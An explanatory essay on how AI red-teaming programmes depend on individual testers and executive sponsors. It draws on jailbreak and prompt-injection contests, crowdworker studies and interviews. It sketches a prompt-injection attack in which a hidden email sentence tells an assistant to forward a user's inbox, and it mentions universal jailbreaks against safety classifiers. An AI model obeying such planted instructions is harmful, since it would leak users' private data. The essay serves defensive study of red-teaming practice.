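# Why red-teaming programmes depend on individual expertise and how to make them institutional

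## What a red-team programme does and why people matter to it

Red teaming means testing something, such as a computer system, a military plan or a whole organisation, by attacking or challenging it as an opponent would. The people who do the attacking are the red team. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes red teaming for AI as methodically probing a system "as an adversary would" to test its safety and security. A red-team programme is the standing arrangement of people, budget, access, methods and reporting lines that makes repeated tests possible. Critics argue that many of these programmes work only while particular people stay.

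*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop wargame that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues instead attribute the colour to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American Cold War wargames. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to attack classified computer systems, and commercial security firms later adopted the method. AI red teaming became widely known only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a hacking conference, tried to make large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) produce harmful output. A US executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an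 ...". The next administration rescinded the order, but the term remains in use.

Red teaming refers to two different activities. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, a 2003 report by the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's outside advisers, counted both playing the adversary and playing devil's advocate as red teaming. A devil's advocate challenges the assumptions in a plan, for instance by asking whether a company needs AI for a particular job. Someone who plays the adversary attacks a working system to find its flaws. The Cyber Scheme (2026), a British certification body for security testers, uses this second sense, defining red teaming as an attack designed to evade detection and test an organisation's defences. An attack produces a demonstration, which is hard to dismiss, whereas a devil's advocate has only an argument, and its influence depends a good deal on who makes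 it. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies have adopted adversarial attacks but neglected to challenge plans. Anyone who compares an AI laboratory with a military red team needs to check which activity the military team did.

### How one test runs

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads a user's email and can send replies. The red team first decides which attacker to imitate. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, say that Google's AI red team starts by defining who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what the attacker wants. Here the attacker might be a stranger who can email the user, has no other access, and wants copies of private messages. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) offers a bank of questions to guide such a description, including which weakness the test is after, why it came ahead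 of others, and how much risk is acceptable. Answering these questions requires judgement. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company organising a test is predicting how its model will affect the world, and that those predictions shape who joins the team and what they try.

Next the team needs access. Security testers agree in writing on what they may touch, in a document called the rules of engagement. Google's rules confine the team to systems that its parent company owns and manages, forbid bribes and threats, and keep real customer data out of every exercise, so testers set up synthetic accounts to attack. Written rules do less to determine how much access a team gets. Across six publicly reported AI exercises, Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers worked under time limits through an ordinary interface, while hand-picked experts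 had fewer restrictions and sometimes got versions of the model without safety guardrails. A host has to trust people before giving them that kind of access, so a newcomer making the same written request could plausibly get less.

Then someone has to think of attacks. The tester might hide a sentence in an incoming email that tells the assistant to forward the inbox, a trick known as prompt injection. If that fails, the tester might disguise the instruction as a calendar request or split it across two messages. Testers can record any attack once it exists, and one exercise by the AI company Anthropic produced a public file of 38,961 of them. The sense of what to try after a refusal is much harder to record. A doctoral student interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) described the possible prompts as a "giant space" that nobody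 could traverse. Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, likens the work more to social engineering (talking people into giving up access) than to the reproducible exploits of ordinary computer security.

People can disagree about whether it is serious if the assistant forwards the inbox in 3 tries out of 50. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes how organisers of the 2024 DEF CON event tried to settle such questions in advance. They counted as a flaw any behaviour that significantly violated the model's published documentation, and they made participants show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output. Written rules like these narrow the disagreement, but somebody still has to decide what "significantly" means. At DEF CON, a team of judges worked through the whole weekend assessing each report by hand.

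Reporting involves both keeping records and persuading people to act on the findings. Google's testers keep a detailed activity log, which lets the defenders compare what they caught with what they missed, and they circulate written accounts of each attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) adds that a red team must advocate fairly for the risk it has found, while the host works with it on a fix. Persuading a product manager to delay a launch depends on the red team's standing, which can't be written into a template.

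The last step is repair. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each problem, rank it, fix it, and verify that the fix has not caused new problems. For the email assistant, engineers might add a filter that blocks the hidden sentence. The tester then replays the original attack fifty times, which requires only the record, and tries close variants, which requires inventing attacks again. The variants matter because many weaknesses in AI models have no known complete fix. Sinha and colleagues advise treating such a weakness as a class of attacks, so a successful repair often stops only some attacks in the class.

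### Discovery and regression testing

Replaying a known attack is regression testing, which checks whether a weakness the organisation knows about is still there or has come back. Discovery means finding a weakness the organisation did not know about. Most programmes need both, and the two depend on people in very different ways.

Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from language models and disclosed it to OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Finding the attack took ingenuity, but catching it the second time would mostly have taken a list of known attacks, some adaptation to a new model, and a person whose job was to run the list. So regression testing can fail even at a company with brilliant testers, because the testers never receive the list or nobody runs it.

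Written procedures and automated tools suit regression testing because the attack already exists and the answer is close to yes or no. They may preserve only a starting point for discovery. Majumdar and colleagues think much of what passes for AI red teaming could be structured and automated, and they reserve "true" red teaming for less mechanical work. If they are right, a programme that lost its best people could still run most of its tests, and would mainly lose its ability to find anything new.

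That loss would be easy to miss. CSET notes that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. If a known attack starts working again, the test for it fails and someone sees it. But if a team stops reporting new weaknesses, either the system may have become safer or the team may have become worse, and the count of findings is the same in both cases. CSET lists changes in the team's membership, along with changes to the model itself, among the things that can alter results.

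Outsiders can't easily tell how laboratory staff divide their time between red teaming and routine checking. Of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 saw red teaming as an open-ended search for failures and two saw it as detecting harms defined beforehand, which is closer to routine checking. But 15 of the 22 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the split is better evidence of how researchers think of red teaming than of how staff at an AI company spend their time.

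### The missing standard

AI red teaming has no shared training standard, so a departing employee may be harder to replace than in the many professions that have one. Feffer and colleagues found no consensus on its scope, its structure or the criteria for judging it. The exercises they studied differed on which threat to test, who should do the testing and what decisions the results should inform. Participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 acknowledged that there were no best practices, and Majumdar and colleagues still described the lack of consensus as a problem in 2025. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on their counterparts in computer security. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a team and its host agree on what the test is for.

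Computer security is further along in defining red-teaming, but the work isn't finished. The Cyber Scheme's *Red Team Definition* says that some clients buy red-team exercises without asking for what they need because definitions aren't standardised.

This account relies on the public record, which is a poor guide to what companies do in private. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own cases, CSET reports that some leading developers are trying to formalise their internal testing, and the routine Fabian describes at Google is fairly orderly. A laboratory may well have a good method of its own, but it cannot yet hire someone who already knows that method or easily check it against those of other laboratories.

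### The argument, taken apart

The claim that red-team programmes depend on individuals is really several claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

1. Discovery rests on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that its holder uses but has not written down and perhaps could not write down fully. If newcomers with good notes find as much as veterans do, this is wrong.
2. Few people have the skill. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) already listed as an open question which skills it takes to undermine AI systems and how those skills are distributed. Fabian calls a strong attacker mindset the most critical asset, but adds that most red teams already have it, which would make the skill less scarce than the argument needs.
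3. A team's influence rests on personal standing, either the testers' own or that of a sponsor, the senior person whose support gives the team its access, budget and hearing. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2003), an article on a military news site, remarks that the few officers who played the enemy honestly in American wargames were unpopular with their superiors because the results were unpredictable. That is thin evidence, though it fits the Defense Science Board's view that red teaming challenges an organisation's norms.
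4. People leave often. Turnover here covers resignation, reassignment and posts lost in a reorganisation. Gillespie and colleagues complain that the public knows very little about who does this work at AI companies, so the rate is hard to establish from outside.
5. Capability therefore falls when these people go, unless the organisation has stored it somewhere else.

A red team can lose the person who finds problems, or it can keep finding them but lose the person who gets them fixed. Writing down attack methods would help with the first loss but do little about the second.

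A programme's key-person dependence is the share of its capability that it would lose if one or a few particular people left. Credit for past findings is a bad measure of it. Suppose a team reported twenty new weaknesses last year and one tester found twelve of them, or 60%. If her colleagues would have found seven of those twelve anyway, the team would have reported only five fewer without her, a loss of 25%. The loss could also exceed 60% if her colleagues got their own ideas from working with her.

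To rely less on individual testers, a company can record what they know in a playbook (a written set of threats, test procedures, severity rules and past cases that a new tester can follow) or build it into automated tools. It can spread skill among colleagues through rotation, the planned movement of people into and out of the team or of teams between targets. It can bring in outsiders, including embedded evaluators, who work inside the laboratory with continuing access but are employed by an outside body. The company or a government can also make testing compulsory, so that it no longer depends on one sponsor's goodwill.

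### The case for leaving it personal

Some people accept most of those premises but draw the opposite lesson: if a red team is useful because of unusual individuals, an organisation that makes the work routine may lose what made it useful. The best support comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), which draws on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models. It concludes that the work is manual and calls for an "alchemist mindset". Most of the interviewees did not see the work as planned or deliberate enough to count as engineering, and one compared it to hacking at something with a machete. Another worry is that staff who know the checklist can prepare for it, whereas a real attacker has never seen it. Feffer and colleagues also cite an earlier warning that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who think they are being audited may share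 less about possible weaknesses.

A related objection is that fixed procedures borrowed from computer security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reject this, arguing that attackers do not care whether a weakness lies in the AI or in the software around it. That is a good reason for teams to have expertise in both, but it does not really answer the worry that a procedure written this year will be out of date next year.

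Still, the evidence for the alchemist view is weaker than it looks. Inie and colleagues did their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, when formal red teams for language models barely existed, and they began with the people most active in online discussions. Red-teaming was then an unorganised hobby, so it was likely to look personal. They still called it a team effort because participants constantly borrowed and reworked one another's prompts, which means some of the skill was already passing from person to person. Military institutions have also treated the habit of mind as teachable. The US Army set up a school for it, and the *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), from the British Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, moves away from dedicated red teams towards a "red team mindset" for anyone with a problem to solve.

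The objection also has much less force against routine regression testing, because replaying a known attack doesn't require special expertise. Computer security teams already work roughly this way. According to Sinha and colleagues, they use shared tools to deal with the easy weaknesses before turning to the complex ones.

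## How much findings depend on who does the testing

If finding new weaknesses takes unwritten skill that few people have, some testers should find far more than others when they attack the same system, and the same people should repeatedly do best. One ranking is not enough to show this, because someone would come first even if the results were due to chance. AI laboratories rarely publish results for individual red-team members, so the closest evidence comes from paid crowdworkers and public contests, where many people attack the same models and the organisers record who succeeds.

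Contests are an imperfect stand-in for a laboratory team. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats them as a way to assess how secure AI systems are, so any information about the testers is a by-product. The organisers also pick the targets, so contestants look for new ways to cause a known harm, which is only part of discovery. Because anyone can enter, contestants probably differ in ability more than a laboratory's hired staff do.

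### Results in crowds and contests

The oldest large data set comes from Anthropic, which paid 324 American crowdworkers to get harmful replies out of models that are now obsolete. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, but this mostly reflects how much each person worked. To separate ability from volume, the researchers scored each conversation automatically for harmfulness and estimated how far each worker's results departed from the average. They found that some workers were particularly effective and others were not.

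The measure of success was not very reliable, though. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, they and the original attackers often disagreed about which had worked. Agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to about 0.5 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. A worker might therefore look unusually good on one reviewer's ratings and ordinary on another's.

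Ganguli and colleagues mention among their study's limitations that a few Anthropic staff, trying the models informally, found successful types of attack that appear nowhere in the data from the 324 crowd workers, who had open-ended instructions. The crowd workers also never tested whether the models would write malicious code, although the models had been trained on some code. Adding more workers of the same kind might not have helped.

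Success was much rarer in a public test that Anthropic ran in February 2025. The company put filters called constitutional classifiers around one of its Claude models and challenged the public to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 13,960 users tried it, 339 passed at least one question, and four passed all eight. Only one of the four, a two-person team, used a method that clearly counted as a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on every question. In an earlier trial of a stricter prototype, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

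A ten-day contest in September 2025 had nearly the opposite result. The security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box set 11 tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that the median active player solved ten of them and 72 players solved all 11. The organisers counted people as active only if they had solved at least one task, which excludes 287 of the 504 who registered, so the median overstates how well entrants did overall. Even so, success was common among active players. The last task, which required several steps, was the only one that most of them failed to solve, with 74 of 217 (34%) succeeding.

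Bozdemir and colleagues also provide some evidence that the same teams succeed repeatedly, which is needed to attribute results to skill. All 124 teams that solved at least ten tasks attempted the last one, and 73 of them (59%) succeeded. Among teams that solved fewer than ten, 46 attempted it and one succeeded. Luck alone would not produce a gap that large. Better teams may also have had more free time that week, but every team in this comparison started the task, so I would be surprised if time explained the whole gap.

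In the largest contest of 2025, a small group of participants made a disproportionate share of the successful attacks, but the total depended little on any one person. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month in which almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times. According to Gray Swan (2025), the security company that hosted the contest, the ten leaders each scored between 835 and 924 "breaks", or successful attacks. Together they made up roughly 0.5% of participants and scored 8,955 breaks, about 14% of the total.

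Five of those ten tied for first place with 924. The contest had 44 target behaviours, and 924 is 44 times 21, so the five had probably broken every combination of model and behaviour that counted. If so, a sponsor who lost the winner would have lost no coverage, because the other four had broken the same combinations. The sponsor might still have lost a distinctive method of attack, which can matter more to the engineers fixing the problem.

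Methods look more personal in a 2026 contest that Gray Swan ran with several laboratories and the British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies five templates among the successful attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes of wording. One person supplied all 63 attacks built on the most widely applicable template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each supplied one of the next three templates, and nine people contributed to the fifth.

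This is the best evidence in the contests that particular people matter to discovery, but the grouping method makes it look stronger than it is. The researchers grouped attacks by how similar their text was, and near-copies of one text usually have one author. If somebody else had the same idea but phrased it differently, the grouping would have missed the connection.

### Hours, prizes, luck and order of discovery

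The same 2026 contest suggests that hours of work explain a good deal of the skew. The top 50 of its 464 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successful attacks. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, compared with about 80 attempts and between two and three successes for each of the other participants. Both groups succeeded about 3% of the time.

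Dziemian and colleagues read the pattern as a sign that a few skilled participants influence the results disproportionately, but persistence explains the equal success rates at least as well. For every model, successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. These figures suggest that a programme that lost one of its most productive testers could recover much of the volume by paying someone else to work the same hours.

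Equal rates don't prove equal skill, however. Good testers may have moved on to harder models once they beat the easy ones, which would lower their average. Success also encourages people to continue, so some of the hours are a result of skill. The shares are also approximate totals, and the 50 people who tried most may not be exactly the 50 who succeeded most. A fair test would compare people who spent the same time on the same model.

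Prizes also affect how breaks are distributed among testers. Zou and colleagues' contest had a pool of $171,800 and rewarded total breaks, speed and being first, which gave the leaders reasons to keep going. The Gray Swan rules also offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten people with the most breaks, and $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to achieve a single break, which could attract people who succeed once and leave. Both incentives widen the gap between the top and bottom of the leaderboard without any change in testers' ability. Pay had a similar effect on Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022. Most earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some mass-produced attacks by changing a word or two in a template.

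The effect of money is harder to assess in Anthropic's 2025 test. The company announced prizes on the third day, and all four complete successes came on the sixth and seventh. The prizes may have attracted better testers or kept people trying, but by the sixth day everyone had also had most of a week to practise. The earlier trial offered up to $15,000 and produced no universal jailbreak, though its prototype blocked more requests and its participants had to get answers to ten questions.

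When successes are rare, luck deserves more attention than it usually gets. The 339 people who passed at least one question in Anthropic's test spent about 3,700 hours on it, or 11 hours each on average. If they were all equally able, and each had a 1.2% chance of passing all eight questions, about four would have done so and looked like an elite. That matches the actual result, so we can't tell from the count alone whether the winners were more skilled than the rest. To show that they were, the same people would have to win again in a second test.

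Crediting only the first person to find a flaw can exaggerate how much the findings depend on that person. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, commonly pay only the first person to report each one. Someone who starts early and works quickly can therefore collect credit for flaws that ten others would have found by the end of the week. An internal team that credits only the first finder will overestimate its fastest member in the same way. Gray Swan's 2025 ranking avoided this by crediting every participant's own breaks and using speed only to separate ties, so it could show that five people had found the same breaks.

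One good idea can also turn into dozens of successes. Dziemian and colleagues noticed that some models began to fail much faster when contestants discovered broadly reusable templates. The leading template produced 63 successes. Counting them as 63 discoveries would overstate its author's productivity, but counting them as one would understate the idea's value. A programme can reasonably use either count, but it has to choose one before it compares its testers.

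### Bounty hunters, code reviewers and usability evaluators

Older security research shows much the same skew. *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015) examined reports on the American platform HackerOne and the Chinese platform Wooyun. A few hunters reported a great many flaws, while most reported few. As with the AI contests, these counts reflect hours worked as well as ability. They also depend on where hunters choose to look. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) found that each further flaw in a bounty programme is harder to find, which gives hunters a reason to move to newly launched programmes where easy flaws remain.

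A controlled study avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to inspect a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of those who seemed most skilled may just have been more willing to call something a flaw.

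That result is some evidence against the claim that a programme depends on a few experts, because it suggests that managers could not have picked the best reviewers from their CVs. It supports the weaker claim that findings depend on who happens to look. The comparison with AI is limited because the application had a short, fixed list of flaws, whereas a language model accepts practically any text as input. Experience may count for more when the search is that open.

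Usability researchers call this dependence on the tester the "evaluator effect". *The Evaluator Effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2001) reviewed 11 studies in which several people assessed the same system with the same method. It measured agreement between each pair of evaluators as the number of problems both had found divided by the number that either had found. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. The effect appeared among experienced evaluators as well as novices, and for severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

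Low agreement among testers means that they find different flaws, not necessarily that a few of them are better. If they are equally good, the team can lose one without missing many more flaws. Suppose each of five testers independently has a one-in-three chance of finding any given flaw. Together they will find 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87% of the flaws. Four testers will find about 80%, so losing any one of the five reduces the number of flaws found by less than a tenth.

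Hertzum and Jacobsen traced much of the disagreement to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. AI red teaming has all three, as the raters' disagreement in Anthropic's 2022 exercise illustrates. Some apparent differences in skill may therefore be differences in interpretation, which clearer rules could reduce. This applies less to tests with a definite outcome, such as whether an email assistant forwarded the inbox, because two testers are unlikely to disagree about the result.

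### Measuring dependence on key people

Software engineers have a blunt measure of how much a project depends on individuals, called the truck factor. It is the smallest number of people who would have to leave (or, in the original joke, be hit by a truck) before the project was in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculated it from the history of changes to a project's files. Their method first identifies the developers who know each file well enough to count as its authors. It then removes the developers with the most files, one at a time, until more than half the files have no author left. The number removed is the truck factor.

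Across 133 popular open-source projects, 65% had a truck factor of one or two. When the researchers asked developers about the results, 67 projects replied. Of these, 84% agreed at least partly that the method had identified the main developers, but only 53% agreed at least partly that the project would be in trouble without them. A later study, *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019), found that 41% of 315 projects that lost all their key developers survived by attracting new ones, so a low truck factor is a warning but a fairly unreliable predictor of collapse.

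A red team could adapt the idea by listing the kinds of test it needs to run and noting who can lead each one unaided. If there are ten kinds and Ana is the only person who can lead six of them, her departure would leave more than half the list with nobody to lead it, so the truck factor is one. Small teams can't score high however talented they are, since a two-person team has a truck factor of at most two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which describes a successor to the system in Anthropic's public test, credits two people by name with red-teaming the classifiers, alongside outside testers.

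The list is the weak point because, although a file's history shows who wrote it, no similar record shows who could invent an attack on an unfamiliar system. A manager would have to rely on opinion or on trial exercises run without Ana.

Another approach starts from findings. Suppose six testers produce 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 5% of a team's severe findings. Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's share and adding up the squares, and the same sum works here:

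0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.26

The team's concentration score is 0.26. Six equally productive testers would score 0.167, and a team in which one person found everything would score 1. Dividing 1 by 0.26 gives about 3.8, so the findings are as concentrated as they would be if 3.8 equally productive people had made them, rather than six. The top two testers account for 65% of the findings.

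The index is easy to calculate and useful for spotting change, such as a fall in a team's effective size from five to three over a year. It is affected by all the problems described above, including hours, luck and credit for being first. With only 20 severe findings a year, one lucky month can change it a lot. It also doesn't measure whether anyone else would have found the same flaws. The leaders of Gray Swan's 2025 contest had an outsized share of the breaks, but on the organisers' own targets they could largely have replaced one another.

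Measuring overlap requires two people to attack the same system separately. Suppose tester A finds 20 flaws and tester B finds 15, including 6 that A also found. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 flaws. Without A, the team would have missed the 14 flaws that only A found, or 48% of the known total. Without B, it would have missed 9, or 31%. Here too, the share of flaws A found (20 of the 29, or 69%) overstates how much the team would have missed without A.

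The overlap also allows an estimate of how many flaws neither tester has found. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Here B found 6 of A's 20 flaws, or 30%. If B also found 30% of all the flaws in the system, then B's 15 are 30% of the total, and the total is 50:

total ≈ (20 × 15) ÷ 6 = 50

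About 21 flaws would remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, the estimate changes a lot if the number of shared flaws changes slightly. The estimated total is 50 with 6 shared flaws, but it would be 75 with 4 and about 38 with 8.

Several assumptions lie behind it:

- The set of flaws stays the same during both searches. If engineers update the model in between, the two testers are counting different things.
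- The testers work independently. If B reads A's notes, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. If they divide the work between them, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high.
- Somebody can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. This is difficult with language models, where two very different prompts may exploit one underlying weakness.
- For a given tester, every flaw is equally easy to find.

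The last assumption is almost certainly false in AI red teaming, and the resulting error can be large. For example, a system might have 200 flaws, of which 16 are easy to find and 184 are hard. A finds 12 of the easy ones and B finds 8, so by chance they would share 12 × 8 ÷ 16 = 6. A also finds 8 hard flaws and B finds 7, but with 184 hard flaws they will probably share none. The totals are the same as above, 20 and 15 with 6 in common, so the formula still gives 50, a quarter of the true number. When some flaws are much easier to find than others, testers tend to find the same easy ones, and the overlap makes the search look more complete than it is. Two similar testers will therefore tend to produce an estimate that is too low.

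Unequal difficulty also affects how much the team would lose if A left. Of the 14 flaws that only A found, 6 were easy and 8 were hard. A replacement as good as B, who finds half the easy flaws and about 4% of the hard ones, would probably recover 3 of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. A team that measures overlap should therefore record how severe each unshared finding was and how long it took to find, and repeat the exercise with different pairs. If another tester could reach most of A's unshared findings with a few more days, the team can pay for that extra time. But if they are mostly flaws that nobody else finds however long they look, hiring another tester will not end the team's dependence on A.

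## How red teams depend on sponsors and stable organisations

A red team can rarely delay a launch or order a repair on its own authority, so skilled testers can find a serious flaw and still fail to change the product. The team needs an executive sponsor who will defend it when its findings are unwelcome. If that sponsor leaves or changes jobs, the programme could lose much of its value even if every good tester stays.

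### Why late findings need a sponsor

Suppose the red team shows that the email assistant will forward private mail to a stranger. If the assistant is still being designed, engineers could spend a few days adding a step where the user approves every outgoing message. Two weeks before release, the same change would mean redesigning screens, repeating tests and perhaps postponing a launch the company has already announced.

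The manager who decides faces a rough comparison. Call the loss to the company if attackers exploit the flaw L, the manager's estimate of the chance that they will p, and the cost of the repair C. The repair is worth making when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

If L is $2 million, an early repair costing $50,000 is worthwhile if the manager puts the chance above 2.5%, while a late repair costing $1 million is worthwhile only if the manager puts it above 50%. Almost any competent report will persuade a manager that the chance exceeds 2.5%. Persuading a manager that it exceeds 50% takes a good deal of trust in the tester, because the manager probably can't judge the attack personally.

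The sponsor matters because the manager may not bear both costs. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date suffers from a delay but may have moved on by the time anyone exploits the flaw. A more senior sponsor, who answers for both, has a reason to overrule that manager. These figures are invented and few managers do the sum explicitly, but the comparison explains why early testing makes a programme less dependent on particular people.

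### What testers in China described

Red teaming often starts late. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They used two interviews to refine their questions and the other 15 for the main study. Six of those 15 participants worked at technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for outside testing firms, and two had joined government projects. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before public release.

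One tester at an outside firm said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another outside tester said his team got into weather-prediction software through a back door, paused sensors linked to the AI system, and generated false reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought the reports might make good social-media promotion, but later ordered the team to stop. The tester remembered them as furious. He said the attack had exposed a weakness in the system's architecture that the defenders had no way to repair.

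The managers in the weather case objected to what the attack implied for the product, though nobody seems to have doubted that it worked. In the sum above, a successful attack raises p, but it can also reveal that C is much larger than anyone had thought.

An engineer who tested a virtual make-up and clothing app had a different experience, because the app had to meet Apple's requirements for release in its App Store. The first results fell short, which put the team under a lot of pressure, and colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. But the director could not solve the problem by pressuring the testers, since Apple would still have refused the app. An outside requirement can partly replace a sponsor, which is part of the case for charters and legal duties.

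The evidence that managers want defenders to win is weak. It comes from two testers, both working for outside firms whose clients could take their business elsewhere. Their accounts may not be independent, since both men talked about false weather or disaster information and described red teams of six, and the researchers found some participants through referrals from others. The managers might also describe events differently. A team that pauses live sensors and disables monitoring may have gone further than its client agreed to, and a responsible manager could reasonably stop it.

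The testers' lack of seniority is better documented. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and their average age was 26. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Even when an intern's attack is good, the intern has little standing to persuade senior engineers to rebuild part of a system.

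Red teams vary in size more than Ren and colleagues suggest when they call them "consistently small". Among the thirteen participants who gave a team size, the median was ten, but one gave 50 and another gave 20 to 30. Being outnumbered by defenders probably matters more than the absolute size of the team, because it left some testers feeling isolated during internal exercises.

### How an organisation narrows the search

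Managers can also weaken a red team by deciding in advance what it may look for. At a large social-media platform, a four-person team monitored a chatbot that commented on users' posts. Each member had a separate list of banned keywords, and the team's discussions did not go beyond those keywords. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion. His job was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot reproduced any of them.

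Lists of banned words are easy to hand over. A new tester can start using them on the first morning, and nobody needs personal standing to report that a banned word appeared. A programme built on such lists depends little on any one person, but mainly because it has given up most of its chance of finding unexpected problems. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in polite language would pass.

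Companies may have little incentive to ask red teams for more than regulators require. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her employer aimed to be the second least compliant company in its industry on AI safety. Regulators were unlikely to single it out in that position, and she thought being the safest would make the customer experience worse. A sponsor with that goal would have little reason to support a red team that finds problems the regulator has not listed.

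The expert with the long list of terms also received a contrary instruction from his manager, who told testers to use their imaginations and skip any attack already documented online, reasoning that engineers would have fixed it. This gives testers room to find new attacks but assumes that someone else is doing the regression testing. That assumption can fail even at large companies, as it did with the data-extraction attack at Google.

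Working closely with developers may narrow the search too. One participant said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the flaws that the training suggests and become less creative, though he was a university researcher giving his impression of company staff. But closeness can also help to get flaws fixed. Two of the participants at technology companies recommended repairs as well as attacking systems, and an engineer is more likely to act on a report that explains where the fault lies. A team that keeps its distance from developers may think more freely but need more help from its sponsor to get anything fixed.

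Eleven of the 15 participants had high hopes for automated testing tools but did not rely on the ones available. They complained that the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly or did not fit their needs. This leaves more of the work to individual people. One tester, however, did use a general-purpose chatbot. He did not have enough convincing misinformation to attack a system, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each false item into many variants. He proposed the method to his team and all of them adopted it, so its use no longer depended on him.

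These interviews are not a representative sample of the industry. The researchers recruited through social networks and referrals, included only two women in the main study, and left out people whose testing did not concern harm to users. A third of the main group worked in universities. Official control of online speech in China probably explains some of the keyword lists, so an American or British laboratory might have quite different practices. The interviews show how a red team can lose influence, but not how often this happens. They also don't establish whether the flaws in the disputed exercises were fixed.

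### Leaders who say they want criticism

Managers may pay for a red team and then resist its findings. Micah Zenko, a foreign-policy researcher who spoke to more than two hundred people in the field for a book on red teaming, offers an explanation in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*. He writes that every senior leader claims to value dissent but remarkably few encourage it. Leaders believe that they already know what is going on in their organisations, or that somebody will warn them about any serious problem in time. Zenko doubts that anyone will, because employees who cannot raise small problems will not raise big ones either.

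After one author's talks on red teaming, junior officers and younger employees often told him they wanted to red-team their own institutions. When he followed up, none reported having done so. People who stay behind to talk to him are probably more frustrated than their colleagues, but their experience suggests that willing testers are easier to find than leaders who will let them start.

Zenko says that his findings apply mainly to devil's advocacy and less to physical or computer break-ins, so they are less relevant to AI laboratories, where red teams mostly attack working systems. But some attacks end up challenging the plan behind the system. Zenko finds that leaders accept criticism of how their organisation operates more readily than criticism of its underlying assumptions. An AI product manager might welcome a report that a filter misses a certain phrase, but resist a report that the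 assistant should never have had permission to send email. A red team would need its sponsor mostly for findings like the second.

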